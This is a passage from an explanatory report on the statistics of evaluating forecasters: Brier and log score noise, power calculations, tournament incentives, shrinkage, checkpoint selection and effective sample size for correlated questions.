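The variance formulas contain p, which is unknown, so analysts estimate the standard error from the scores themselves. METplus' *Appendix D Confidence Intervals*, part of the manual for a weather-verification package, gives a formula from Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*. The squared standard error is the variance of the individual scores divided by the number of forecasts, where the variance is the mean fourth power of the forecast errors minus the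 square of the mean Brier score.

The usual estimate of the standard error includes both outcome noise and differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose 50 questions have a true probability of 50%, another 50 have a true probability of 90%, and the forecaster gives the correct probability for each. Outcome noise alone gives the average Brier score a standard error of 0.017, but the usual estimate is about 0.019 because the two halves differ in difficulty (own arithmetic). The larger figure is appropriate for predicting the forecaster's average on a new sample of similar questions, while the smaller one describes how much luck affected the average on these particular questions.

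The estimate can fail badly for confident forecasters. If a forecaster correctly gives a 99% probability to each of a hundred independent questions, there is a 37% chance that all of them resolve yes. The scores are then identical, so the estimated standard error is zero. The true standard error is 0.0098 for the Brier score and 0.046 for the log score, each about as large as the expected average score (own arithmetic).

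### Why forecasters should answer the same questions

Answering more questions shrinks the standard error but not the difference in difficulty between two question sets. The average entropy of 50% questions is 0.16 above that of 90% questions, however many there are. Entropic Thoughts' rough table of typical scores gives the same score, 0.30, for the best forecasters on questions that resolve more than a year away and for people off the street on questions that resolve less than a month away.

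Weather forecasters have tried to correct for difficulty with a *skill score*, the percentage improvement over always forecasting the historical frequency of rain. But when Lai and colleagues calculated skill scores for one-day rain forecasts in six American cities, from Las Vegas to Portland, the scores still rose steeply with how often it rained, with a slope of 0.95. Winkler's alternative, which adjusts each forecast separately and remains proper, had a slope of only 0.12. MacKay adds that rescaling by the base rate also rescales the penalty, and concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different tournaments.

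When two forecasters answer the same questions, much of the exposure usually cancels along with the entropy. The paired score difference has variance 4(q − q′)²p(1 − p), where q and q′ are the two forecasts, so chance adds little to the difference when the forecasts are close. Suppose the evidence supports 90% and the forecasters say 90% and 85%. The difference between their scores has an SD of 0.03 if they answer the same question, compared with 0.319 if they answer separate but equally difficult ones. The expected difference is 0.0025 either way, so using separate questions would take more than a hundred times as many to reach the same precision (own arithmetic).

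Pairing does less for forecasts near 50%, because their scores depend little on the outcome and so have little noise to cancel. It can even add outcome noise when the forecasters are on opposite sides of 50%, because an outcome that improves one score then worsens the other. With p = 0.5 and forecasts of 40% and 60%, the SD of the score difference is 0.2 on a shared question and 0.14 on separate ones (own arithmetic). Sharing questions is still worthwhile in practice, since nobody can be sure that two separate sets are equally difficult.

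The variance of a paired difference still depends on the unknown p, but p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4. MacKay uses this to show that if two forecasters' probabilities differ by a root-mean-square amount δ, the standard error of their average Brier difference over N questions is at most δ/√N. For δ = 0.1 and a hundred questions, that is 0.01. This bound is close to the true standard error when most probabilities are near 50%, and about 1.7 times the true standard error when they are all near 90%.

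Lai and colleagues applied the same limit to daily National Weather Service rain forecasts for Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009, with all lead times scored on the same days. Forecasts made one day ahead had an average Brier score of 0.125. Those made two days ahead were worse by 0.021, with a 95% interval of ±0.010. The average worsened with each further day of lead time, but the steps from four days to five and from six to seven were too small to distinguish from luck.

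A better estimate of p(1 − p) is possible when several events share the same probability, as a bank may assume for loans in one risk category. For two such loans, the chance that exactly one defaults is 2p(1 − p), so counting ½ when their outcomes differ and 0 when they agree gives the right variance on average. Lai and colleagues extend this to groups of any size. They then subtract the estimated variance from the average Brier score to estimate the average penalty (q − p)² without knowing any individual p. If the loans in a group have different risks, the method overestimates the variance. This makes confidence intervals too wide, which is the safer mistake, but it also makes the estimated penalty too small.

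### Noise in calibration and discrimination

Foster and Hart split the average Brier score into a calibration score and a refinement score. Analysts often group similar forecasts into bins and divide the refinement score again, so that the average Brier score becomes

base-rate variance + calibration score − discrimination.

The base-rate variance is the score a forecaster would get by always forecasting the overall frequency of yes. *Discrimination* measures how much the frequency of yes varies between bins. Meteorologists call discrimination "resolution", which is unrelated to how a question resolves.

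These components are noisy too, and the usual estimates of them are biased. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the frequency in each bin will differ from the forecast by chance, and because the differences are squared, they add up instead of cancelling. With K bins and N questions, this adds about K/N times the average p(1 − p) to the calibration score. For ten bins, a hundred questions and an average p(1 − p) of 0.18, that is 0.018, the score a forecaster would get for being 13 percentage points off every time (own arithmetic).

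*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) derives approximate variances for the components of the Brier score and tests them on artificial data. The simulated forecaster gave correct probabilities for events with probabilities from 5% to 45%, but said 100% for events with a probability of 55%. The true calibration score was 0.034 and the true discrimination was 0.029, so always giving the base rate would have scored slightly better. Over repeated sets of 250 forecasts, the estimates had SDs of about 0.012 and 0.008, both larger than the 0.005 difference between the true values. The usual estimates were also about 0.003 too high on average. A correction by Ferro and Fricker removed most of this bias, but it can produce impossible negative values.

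Siegert then scored ten years of daily forecasts of unusually warm days in Dresden. Discrimination was 0.054 with an SD of 0.003, so the forecasts separated warm days from others. The corrected calibration score was 0.0004 with an SD of about 0.0005, which is consistent with perfect calibration. Siegert still considered the error bars wide given more than 3,000 forecasts. His variances assume that the days are independent.

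Decomposing the Brier score poses a further difficulty in forecasting tournaments, where "yes" has no common meaning across questions. Rewording "Will the ceasefire hold?" as "Will the ceasefire break?" turns a forecast of 80% into one of 20%. The Brier score stays the same, but its components change because the forecast moves to another bin and the base rate changes. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) addresses this by averaging the components over many possible ways of labelling the answers. The method requires all forecasters to answer the same questions.

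## How many questions separate skill from luck

When every event has a hidden probability of 50%, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off scores 0.01 worse on average than a perfect one. The signal-to-noise ratio of this difference is 0.1 on a single question and grows to 0.1 × √N when the scores are averaged over N independent questions.

After 100 questions the ratio is 1. An average over many independent questions roughly follows a normal curve, and a normal variable falls more than one standard deviation below its mean about 16% of the time. MacKay concludes that the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating the perfect one after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400. We can check the 16% figure by counting if the worse forecaster says 60% every time. The perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on every question, and the worse one does better overall if at least 56 of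 the 100 events happen. The chance of that is 14%, with another 5% chance of a tie at exactly 55 (own arithmetic).

### Questions needed for a convincing result

Researchers usually want more than a win before they call one forecaster better. A significance test at the 5% level declares a difference only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which two equally good forecasters would produce 5% of the time. The *power* of the test is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. To get 80% of results past the 1.96 mark, the expected difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. If r is the signal-to-noise ratio on one question, then r√N = 2.8, and

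N = (2.8/r)² ≈ 7.84/r².

The table applies this to a forecaster with errors of a fixed size against a perfect one (own arithmetic).

| Hidden probability | Error | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | about 780 |
| 50% | 5 points | about 3,100 |
| 90% | 10 points | about 280 |
| 90% | 5 points | about 1,100 |

Halving the error requires four times as many questions. Few human tournaments have close to this many. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a well-known series of tournaments with seasons of about nine months and over 100 questions each. At 100 questions a season, 780 questions would take almost six years. Han and colleagues' system keeps 500 questions a day, so a model could answer 780 in two days, although questions from the same day may depend on the same events and therefore provide less independent evidence.

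### Two imperfect forecasters

Real tournaments have no perfect forecasters, so suppose instead that one forecaster is always 10 points off and another is always 15 points off, again with hidden probabilities of 50%. The expected difference between their Brier scores is 0.15² − 0.10² = 0.0125, which is larger than the 0.01 in the first example. But the noise is also larger, because both forecasts now differ from 50%. If each forecaster is as likely to be too high as too low, independently of the other, their forecasts are sometimes 5 points apart and sometimes 25, with a root-mean-square gap of 18 points. When the hidden probability is 50%, the standard deviation of the score difference equals this gap, 0.18. The expected difference is therefore 0.069 standard deviations, and 80% power requires about 1,600 questions.

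The number of questions needed depends heavily on whether the two forecasters make the same mistakes. About 125 questions are enough if they always err in the same direction, which puts their forecasts 5 points apart, but about 3,100 are needed if they always err in opposite directions, which puts them 25 points apart. The expected difference in score is 0.0125 in every case (own arithmetic). Two forecasters who read the same news and misjudge it in the same way are much easier to rank than two who are wrong for unrelated reasons.

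MacKay gives a rule of thumb for comparing two real forecasters, whose errors nobody knows. If their probabilities typically differ by 0.1 and they answer 100 questions, equal ability looks implausible when their average Brier scores differ by more than 0.02, which is two standard errors. A perfect forecaster usually wouldn't lead by that much over someone whose probabilities are off by 0.1, because the expected gap is only 0.01.

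MacKay won a forecasting tournament at York on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, with an average Brier score of 0.298. Assigning equal probability to the three possible results would have scored 0.333. He beat the runner-up by 0.002, and in both of the tournaments that York scored this way, first and third place were less than 0.01 apart. He concludes that the winner was probably lucky each time, and that the top 15 to 20 players could be ranked only to within three to five places. A yes/no tournament would need 10,000 questions for a margin of 0.002 to reach two standard errors if the forecasts differ by 0.1 (own arithmetic).

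### What simulations find

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true probabilities and so can check which forecaster was better. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions, ten at each true probability from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points. On each question, a simulated forecaster with an error of 10 points randomly adds 10 points to the true probability or subtracts 10 from it. Forecasts that would fall below 0% or above 100% are set to that limit. Some of his results are below.

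| Better forecaster's error | Worse forecaster's error | Better one wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 points | 73% |
| 0 points | 10 points | 87% |
| 5 points | 10 points | 77% |
| 10 points | 15 points | 78% |
| 10 points | 20 points | 92% |
| 20 points | 25 points | 76% |

In Aldous's summary, a forecaster who is five points more accurate has roughly a 75% chance of winning, and one who is ten points more accurate has roughly a 90% chance. The signal-to-noise ratio gives similar results. When a forecaster who is off by 10 points competes against one who is off by 15, it gives the better forecaster a 76% chance if every hidden probability is 50%, and about 80% for Aldous's mix, where many events are more predictable (own arithmetic).

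*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a post by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports a simulation that also tested for significance. Each of the 1,000 replications used 1,000 true probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The author created noisy forecasters by converting each probability to log-odds, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1, and converting the result back. This made their errors smaller in percentage points near 0% and 100%. The author compared each noisy forecaster with a perfect one on the log score, using a paired t-test, which divides the average score difference by its estimated standard error.

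At a noise level of 0.5, forecasts were off by 6.5 points on average, and the noisy forecaster beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. At a noise level of 1, the noisy forecaster won 8% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the perfect forecaster's advantage was significant on a t-test less than half the time. For a noise level of 0.5, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.10, nearly the same as for a 10-point error at 50%, so 80% power would again require between 700 and 800 questions (own arithmetic).

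### Winning and winning significantly

The next table shows how much the two standards differ for a perfect forecaster and one who is 10 points off, when the hidden probabilities are 50% (own arithmetic).

| Questions | Perfect forecaster wins | Wins significantly |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 7% |
| 100 | 84% | 17% |
| 400 | 98% | 52% |
| 780 | 99.7% | 80% |

The perfect forecaster wins with any score difference above zero, but the win is significant only if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. After 100 questions, the expected difference is only one standard error. The threshold for significance is higher because someone wins even when two forecasters are equally good. A significance test has to allow for the possibility that they are, while a simulated contest between a perfect and an imperfect forecaster rules it out.

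Which standard to use depends on the decision. Someone who must hire one of two forecasters at the same wage should hire the one with the better score, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. If one is perfect and the other is 10 percentage points off, this rule picks the better forecaster 84% of the time after 100 questions. Hiring the worse one worsens the expected score by 0.01 per future question, so relying on the tournament worsens it by an average of 0.0016 per question compared with always hiring the better one. Someone who would have to pay extra for the better forecaster, or who wants to claim that a training method works, has more reason to wait for significance.

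A reader of the Metaculus post asked whether anyone should care about a difference too small to detect with 100 questions. The author replied that being consistently wrong by 10 percentage points matters, as betting shows. Suppose a bookmaker offers fair odds for 60% on events with a true probability of 50%, and a gambler who knows this bets the Kelly fraction each time. After 100 bets with the expected 50 yeses, the gambler has 7.7 times the starting money (own arithmetic). A test on the same 100 questions would have only a 17% chance of finding the gambler's forecasts significantly better than the bookmaker's.

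So a small difference can matter a lot if people use the forecasts often enough. The objection holds for someone who needs advice on only a handful of decisions, or when acting on the difference costs something. MacKay notes that his winning margin of 0.002 over a player who had copied bookmakers' odds was smaller than the bookmakers' profit margin, so he could not have made money from it. Another comment on the Metaculus post suggests that the simulated differences were small by real standards, since average scores differed by about 0.05 even among the top 20 forecasters in a recent Metaculus tournament. But real score differences include luck, so they overstate differences in skill.

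### Many contestants

In a tournament with hundreds of entrants, many more people can win by luck than in a one-on-one contest. Aldous simulated a tournament on the same 100 questions with 300 contestants whose errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

Aldous explains that the most accurate contestants all make almost the same forecasts and so get almost the same score, which means that adding more of them barely changes the best score in that group. Contestants with errors of around 10 points do worse on average, but their forecasts differ from each other. With so many of them, someone's errors will mostly be in the direction of the actual outcomes.

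The arithmetic is easier if every true probability is 50%, a case Aldous also discusses. The perfect forecaster then has an average Brier score of exactly 0.25, and each contestant's luck is independent of everyone else's. About 40 of the 300 contestants should beat 0.25 by chance. Aldous expects a winning score of around 0.23. That is 4.5 standard deviations better than the expected score of a contestant with 5-point errors, 2.8 for one with 14-point errors, and 3.7 for one with 30-point errors. Such a score is therefore most likely to come from a contestant with errors of about 14 points, who ranks around 140th in skill (own arithmetic).

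The result depends on how good the best contestants are. When Aldous raised the range of errors to 5–35 points and then higher, the chance of winning soon did decrease with rank, though the best forecasters still won less often than one might guess. If nobody is close to perfect, the top contestants also disagree with each other and can get lucky scores themselves.

The paradox also depends on contestants' errors being independent, which Aldous considers the more serious weakness of his model. Real contestants read the same evidence, and when it is misleading, most of them err in the same direction. In a version he tried where everyone overestimates every probability, the most accurate contestant has a comparatively large chance of winning, because the person who overestimated least wins whenever fewer events happen than expected. When half the contestants overestimate and half underestimate,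 the best contestants tend to win if the outcomes are balanced, and biased ones if the outcomes are lopsided. Real tournaments probably lie between these versions, so the paradox is better evidence that a winner may be mediocre than that winners usually are.

### Prizes for first place

So far the contestants have been honest. A prize for the top few places gives them a reason to add noise deliberately, since only a very good score earns anything and a terrible one costs no more than a middling one. To measure this incentive, Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated tournaments of ten yes/no questions with 35 contestants:

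- Ten skilled forecasters, whose errors were at most half a bit (about 9 points at 50%, if a bit is a doubling of the odds).
- Ten equally skilled forecasters who moved every forecast a little towards 0% or 100%.
- Five equally skilled forecasters who took the question closest to 50% and changed their answer to 0% or 100% at random.
- Ten unskilled forecasters, whose errors were as large as two bits, or 30 points at 50%.

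Across 10,000 tournaments, the forecasters who gambled on one question reached the top five most often, followed by the unskilled forecasters, then those who exaggerated every forecast, and finally the honest skilled forecasters.

Changing a 50% forecast to 0% or 100% replaces a certain Brier score of 0.25 with an even chance of 0 or 1. Over ten questions, this one change improves the average score by 0.025 half the time and worsens it by 0.075 the other half (own arithmetic). The gamble works because there is no prize for avoiding last place, and among skilled forecasters with similar scores, an improvement of 0.025 can move a forecaster up several places.

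Even a perfect forecaster can have an incentive to distort answers. Sempere and Lawsen also simulated tournaments in which forecasters give a probability distribution for a number. With five questions and 30 other players, a perfect forecaster who reported honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The benefit of distorting a single answer was much smaller in tournaments with more than about ten questions.

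Contestants near the top of a real leaderboard face the same choice. MacKay expects players in second or third place to make bolder forecasts in the last few games, while the leader has a reason to be cautious. In 2010 he chose caution himself, replacing his probabilities for the last games with less extreme ones that turned out to be close to the bookmakers' odds. York later switched to the log score, and some players who claimed certainty in the last games and were wrong finished with an infinitely bad score.

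Sempere and Lawsen suggest replacing fixed prizes with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, so that improving the expected score always improves the expected prize. They also recommend using many more questions. Even with both changes, contestants who care mostly about being known as the winner would still have an incentive to misreport their probabilities, so Sempere and Lawsen also suggest keeping winners anonymous. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes a way to select a single winner that keeps honest forecasts optimal when events are independent. Its chance of selecting the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

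### Evidence that skill persists

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found that individual forecasters' accuracy was surprisingly consistent across questions. They analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events, made over two years in a tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community. Sceptics had argued that accurate political forecasts are lucky matches between events and what the forecaster already believed. If so, individual accuracy would show little or no consistency, and one year's best forecasters would be ordinary the next.

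Their group, the Good Judgment Project, also put the top 2% of performers each year into teams of "superforecasters". *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions and, two years in a row, did not regress toward the mean as expected. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a blogger's summary of Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, gives a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 in who was most accurate and says about 70% of superforecasters kept their status the next year.

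Luck and stable skill alone don't explain both of these numbers. With a correlation of 0.65 and normally distributed scores, only about 27% of one year's top 2% should be in the top 2% the next year (own arithmetic). Keeping the title may have been easier than earning it, but the elite teams probably helped too. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters in teams, who shared news and argued about evidence, were more accurate than those who worked alone. Aldous likewise sees a need for some scrutiny of the assumption that a good tournament result is strong evidence of ability. Aldous adds that the case for training would be stronger if selection mattered less than people thought.

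Correlations across everyone in a tournament are a better measure than the record of its stars. Atanasov and Himmelstein collect several:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, two random halves of each person's questions | 0.75 |
| Good Judgment Project, ranks in successive seasons, probability forecasts | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Good Judgment Project, ranks in successive seasons, prediction-market earnings | 0.25 and 0.18 |
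| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, two sets of questions, first season | 0.36 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, two sets of questions, second season | 0.54 |

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition was a later IARPA tournament. All of these correlations are well above zero, so skill exists. The 0.75 is surprisingly high, given that the 515 forecasters behind it had answered only about 21 questions in each half, a small fraction of the 780 in the power calculation. But that calculation compared two fairly good forecasters, and an open tournament also attracts people who guess wildly or stop updating their forecasts. The differences in skill across such a crowd can be much larger than the noise, even if it is impossible to tell which of the top ten is best.

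Good scores can also persist for reasons other than foresight. A forecaster who always picked easy questions would get good raw scores every year, but the 0.75 avoids this problem because it uses scores standardised against other people's results on the same question. The effect of the scoring rule is harder to rule out. Many platforms average a forecaster's daily scores over the time a question stays open, and Sempere and Lawsen show that this is not proper when a yes closes the question early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks and no chance after that, and the question stays open for a year unless it happens. A forecast made in those two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens but only 2/52 of it otherwise, so forecasting 74% gives a better expected score than the honest 10%. The Good Judgment Project pointed out the flaw to IARPA during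 the original tournament, but other participants voted not to correct it. Sempere and Lawsen guess that it had little effect on the project's findings.

### Shrinking scores towards the mean

Since scores contain both skill and luck, the best estimate of a forecaster's skill lies between their own score and the average. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, start from the basic equation of classical test theory, in which an observed score is a person's true level plus random error. If both vary normally across people, the best estimate is

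estimated skill = group mean + R × (observed score − group mean),

where R, the *reliability*, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. If scores were all luck, R would be 0 and everyone would get the group mean. If there were no luck, R would be 1 and everyone would keep their own score.

The persistence studies provide estimates of R. If forecasters' skill stays constant and their luck is independent, the correlation between their scores on two equally long sets of questions equals R. Suppose R is 0.4 for a season of 100 questions, the group mean is 0.20 and one forecaster scored 0.15. The forecaster's estimated skill is 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.18, so more than half of the apparent advantage should disappear next season. If the forecaster had averaged 0.15 over four seasons, the noise variance would be a quarter as large, R would rise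 to 0.73, and the estimate would be 0.164 (own arithmetic).

Shrinkage can change the ranking only if some forecasters have answered fewer questions than others. Suppose a newcomer in the same tournament has scored 0.12 on ten questions. That is the best raw score so far, but R for ten questions is only about 0.06, so the estimate is 0.195, worse than the 0.18 for the forecaster who scored 0.15 over a full season (own arithmetic). Because short records are noisier, they tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of raw leaderboards.

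We can also adjust the group mean for what else we know about a person. Himmelstein and colleagues found that intelligence tests taken before the tournament predicted accuracy. The tests were useful when there was little past performance to judge by, but past performance became the stronger predictor as results accumulated. A newcomer with high test scores should therefore start with a higher estimate of skill than the average newcomer, and that estimate should gradually depend more on their forecasts. Himmelstein and colleagues also warn that the basic equation works only if everyone answers the same questions or the scores are adjusted for difficulty, including how close to the resolution date each forecast was made.

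### Choosing the best checkpoint

A developer who trains a forecasting model usually saves copies of its parameters, called *checkpoints*, during training and picks the one with the best score on a set of resolved questions. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints and 500 independent questions with hidden probabilities near 50%. Suppose also that the checkpoints' forecasts vary independently of one another, with any two typically differing by 10 percentage points. The difference between two checkpoints' average Brier scores then has a standard error of 0.0045. If all 20 are equally good, the one with the best score will still beat the average checkpoint by about 0.006, which is the penalty for missing the hidden probabilities by almost 8 percentage points.

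If the checkpoints do differ in skill, and skill contributes as much to the spread of scores as luck does, R is 0.5. The winner will look about 0.008 better than the average checkpoint, but only half of that lead comes from skill. Picking it is still right, because no other checkpoint has a better expected score. Reporting the winning score as the model's performance would be a mistake, since the model's score on new questions of equal difficulty should be about 0.004 worse (own arithmetic). The developer can avoid this by setting aside some questions, choosing the checkpoint without them, and reporting its score on those questions only.

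A significance test also needs more questions when there are more candidates. If a developer compares 20 checkpoints with a fixed baseline and accepts any result that passes at the 5% level, there may be a large chance that at least one passes by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.02 standard errors. Detecting a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 with 80% power then takes about 1,500 questions instead of 780 (own arithmetic).

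The number of questions needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) calls a forecaster *ε-optimal* if their accuracy is within ε of the best. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that, for small ε, any competition that reliably selects an ε-optimal forecaster from n candidates needs at least a constant times log(n)/ε² events. Going from 20 checkpoints to 400 doubles this bound, while halving ε quadruples it. The bound covers the hardest cases, in which candidates make very different forecasts but have nearly the same accuracy. Neighbouring checkpoints usually make similar forecasts, so much of their luck cancels and comparing them may take fewer questions.

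Aldous's paradox also arises when most checkpoints make similar forecasts and a few differ. The scores of those few vary the most relative to the group, so one of them may win even if it is worse on average. A checkpoint that wins with unusual forecasts therefore needs a larger correction for luck than one that wins while mostly agreeing with the others.

Averaging the forecasts of several checkpoints removes the need to choose the best one. MacKay notes that the average forecast of a group scores better than the group's members score on average. Two forecasters with independent 10-point errors each have a penalty of 0.01, but their average forecast has a mean penalty of 0.005, because their errors cancel half the time (own arithmetic). Checkpoints from the same training run probably share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller, and running several checkpoints takes more compute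 than running one.

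## Correlated outcomes and effective sample size

The question counts so far assume independent questions, but real question sets are rarely independent. In 2024 Metaculus asked, for each of 15 countries, whether it would confirm infections with a particular strain of mpox before January 2025. If the virus spread, many of the 15 questions would resolve yes, and if it stayed contained, most would resolve no. If all 15 were certain to resolve the same way, they would provide no more information about a forecaster's skill than one question. Metaculus puts their actual value between that of one question and that of 15 independent questions.

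### Counting correlated questions

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision as the correlated questions at hand. Suppose n questions fall into equal blocks of m. On every question, the difference between two forecasters' scores has variance σ². Differences in the same block have correlation r, and different blocks are independent. A block contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the sum of its differences has variance

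mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r].

With n/m such blocks, the average over all n questions has variance

(σ²/n)[1 + (m − 1)r].

For N independent questions the variance would be σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If 200 questions fall into 10 blocks of 20, with a correlation of r = 0.3 within each block, the effective sample size is 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 30. The standard error is 2.6 times what it would be if the questions were independent. When the hidden probabilities are 50%, over 200 independent questions a perfect forecaster has a 92% chance of beating someone who is 10 percentage points off, but over 30 the chance is only about 71% (own arithmetic).

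The next table shows what happens when someone adds questions to that set, still with r = 0.3 (own arithmetic).

| Blocks | Questions per block | Total questions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 31 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 33 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 60 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 |

Doubling the number of blocks doubles the effective sample size, while making the existing blocks ten times larger adds only three to it. A block counts as at most 1/r independent questions (here 3.3), however many it contains, and the standard error of its average never falls below σ√r. Adding fifty countries to the mpox set would not bring the standard error below this limit, because their outcomes would all depend on the same behavior of the virus.

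Correlations can also be negative. In a set of 100 questions, each on whether a different cardinal will become the next Pope, a yes on one rules out a yes on the others. If r is negative, the formula gives an effective sample size larger than n.

### Which correlations matter

The r in the formula is the correlation between score differences, which can be very different from the correlation between outcomes. A forecaster who says p + d scores worse than a perfect one by d² − 2d(X − p). Only X is random, so for two questions with errors d₁ and d₂ the covariance of the score differences is

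4 × d₁ × d₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂).

Dividing by the two standard deviations cancels the size of the errors and leaves the correlation between the outcomes, with its sign reversed if one forecast was too high and the other too low.

Suppose a block has 20 questions with hidden probabilities of 50%, each pair of outcomes has correlation 0.3, and every forecast is off by 10 percentage points. If all 20 forecasts are too high, the average score difference has 6.7 times the variance it would have with independent outcomes. If 14 are too high and 6 too low, the factor is 1.7. If they split evenly, it is 0.7, so the correlation reduces the variance, because luck that hurts half the forecasts helps the other half. When the signs of the errors are random and independent, the factor averages exactly 1 (own arithmetic).

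Correlated outcomes do the most harm when a forecaster misjudges the common cause. A forecaster who overestimates how easily mpox spreads will give probabilities that are too high for all 15 countries, and the result will depend mostly on one fact about the virus. Correlated outcomes do much less harm when the forecaster's errors come from misreading each country's testing policy. Rewording the questions makes no difference, because changing "Will it spread?" to "Will it stay contained?" reverses the sign of both the error and the covariance.

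When neither forecaster is perfect, the gap between their forecasts replaces d. Two forecasters who overestimate the virus's spread by the same amount have no gap, so there is no noise in their comparison. Their individual scores are still noisy. The covariance of one forecaster's own Brier scores is (1 − 2q₁)(1 − 2q₂)Cov(X₁, X₂), so someone who says 5% for every country will do well or badly on all of them together.

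Language models do make errors that lean one way. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of forecasting and research models on 1,499 model-written questions about late 2025. The average forecast was between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved yes. When a common cause moves the answers together, a general lean towards yes adds noise to a comparison with a perfect forecaster. Comparisons between the five combinations are less affected, because they share most of the lean.

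### Treating an uncertain election as settled

Paleka and colleagues describe a system that, in September 2024, has to predict political and economic events in 2025, such as whether the American government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under both winners and averages the two. Another assumes that one candidate will win.

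Suppose an election is a toss-up and many questions depend on it, each with an 80% chance of a yes under one winner and 20% under the other. The honest forecast for each question is 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who assumes the first candidate will win says 80% every time, for an expected average score of 0.16 if that candidate wins and 0.52 otherwise. The mean of these is 0.34, much worse than 0.25, yet this forecaster will get the better score about half the time (own arithmetic).

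Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model of coin flips. A hidden fair coin decides whether all later flips have a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. One forecaster always says two-thirds, another always says one-third, and an honest one says one-half, which is the correct probability for each flip if nobody has seen the hidden coin. Their expected log scores per flip follow, with the averages added here.

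| Forecast | Hidden coin favours heads | Hidden coin favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| One-third | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| One-half | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but comes second in both columns. This forecaster beats both rivals 18% of the time over 20 flips, but only 4% over 100 flips. Adding questions lowers the honest forecaster's chance of beating both rivals because the results show more clearly which way the hidden coin fell.

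Against the two-thirds forecaster alone, the honest forecaster wins 52% of contests when all 100 flips share one hidden coin. If each flip had its own hidden coin, its chance of heads would still be 50%, but the honest forecaster would win 96% of the time. Sharing a coin creates a correlation of only 1/9 between flips, but this reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 8.3. Treating the flips as 8.3 independent questions still overstates the honest forecaster's chance of winning, at 69% under the usual normal approximation (own arithmetic). The effective sample size gives the right variance, but the normal curve has a single peak, while results from one hidden coin cluster around two values.

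Even without deliberate gambling, if a developer tests many models that lean in different directions, the top scorer will tend to be one whose lean happened to match events. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models commit to one scenario across questions, since their forecasts aren't very consistent with each other. They also quote the human winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

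### A guarantee for blocks of correlated events

*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* studies how correlated events can be while still allowing a competition to find a good forecaster. Under its measure, *(b, c)-block correlation*, each event must have a set of at most b events, including itself, that may influence it by any amount. Learning the results of all the events outside the set must change the event's probability by less than c.

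The paper's example is elections to the American House of Representatives. A ballot measure in New York may raise turnout in every district in the state without affecting Los Angeles, so each state's districts form a block, and b is the number of districts in the largest state. National issues and presidential candidates shift every race slightly, and c limits that shift.

Selecting an ε-optimal forecaster from n candidates takes on the order of log(n)/ε² events when the events are independent. The paper proves that b² log(n)/ε² events are enough under block correlation, provided c is at most ε/20. The competition's winner has to be chosen by Multiplicative Weights, a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning grows exponentially with their total score. Forecasters then have little to gain by misreporting.

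The factor b² is larger than the simplest case requires. If events come in separate blocks of b identical events, m events contain m/b independent ones, so b times as many events are enough. The effective sample size formula gives the same factor for r = 1. The guarantee also covers more complicated patterns, in which blocks overlap or one event influences another but is not influenced by it.

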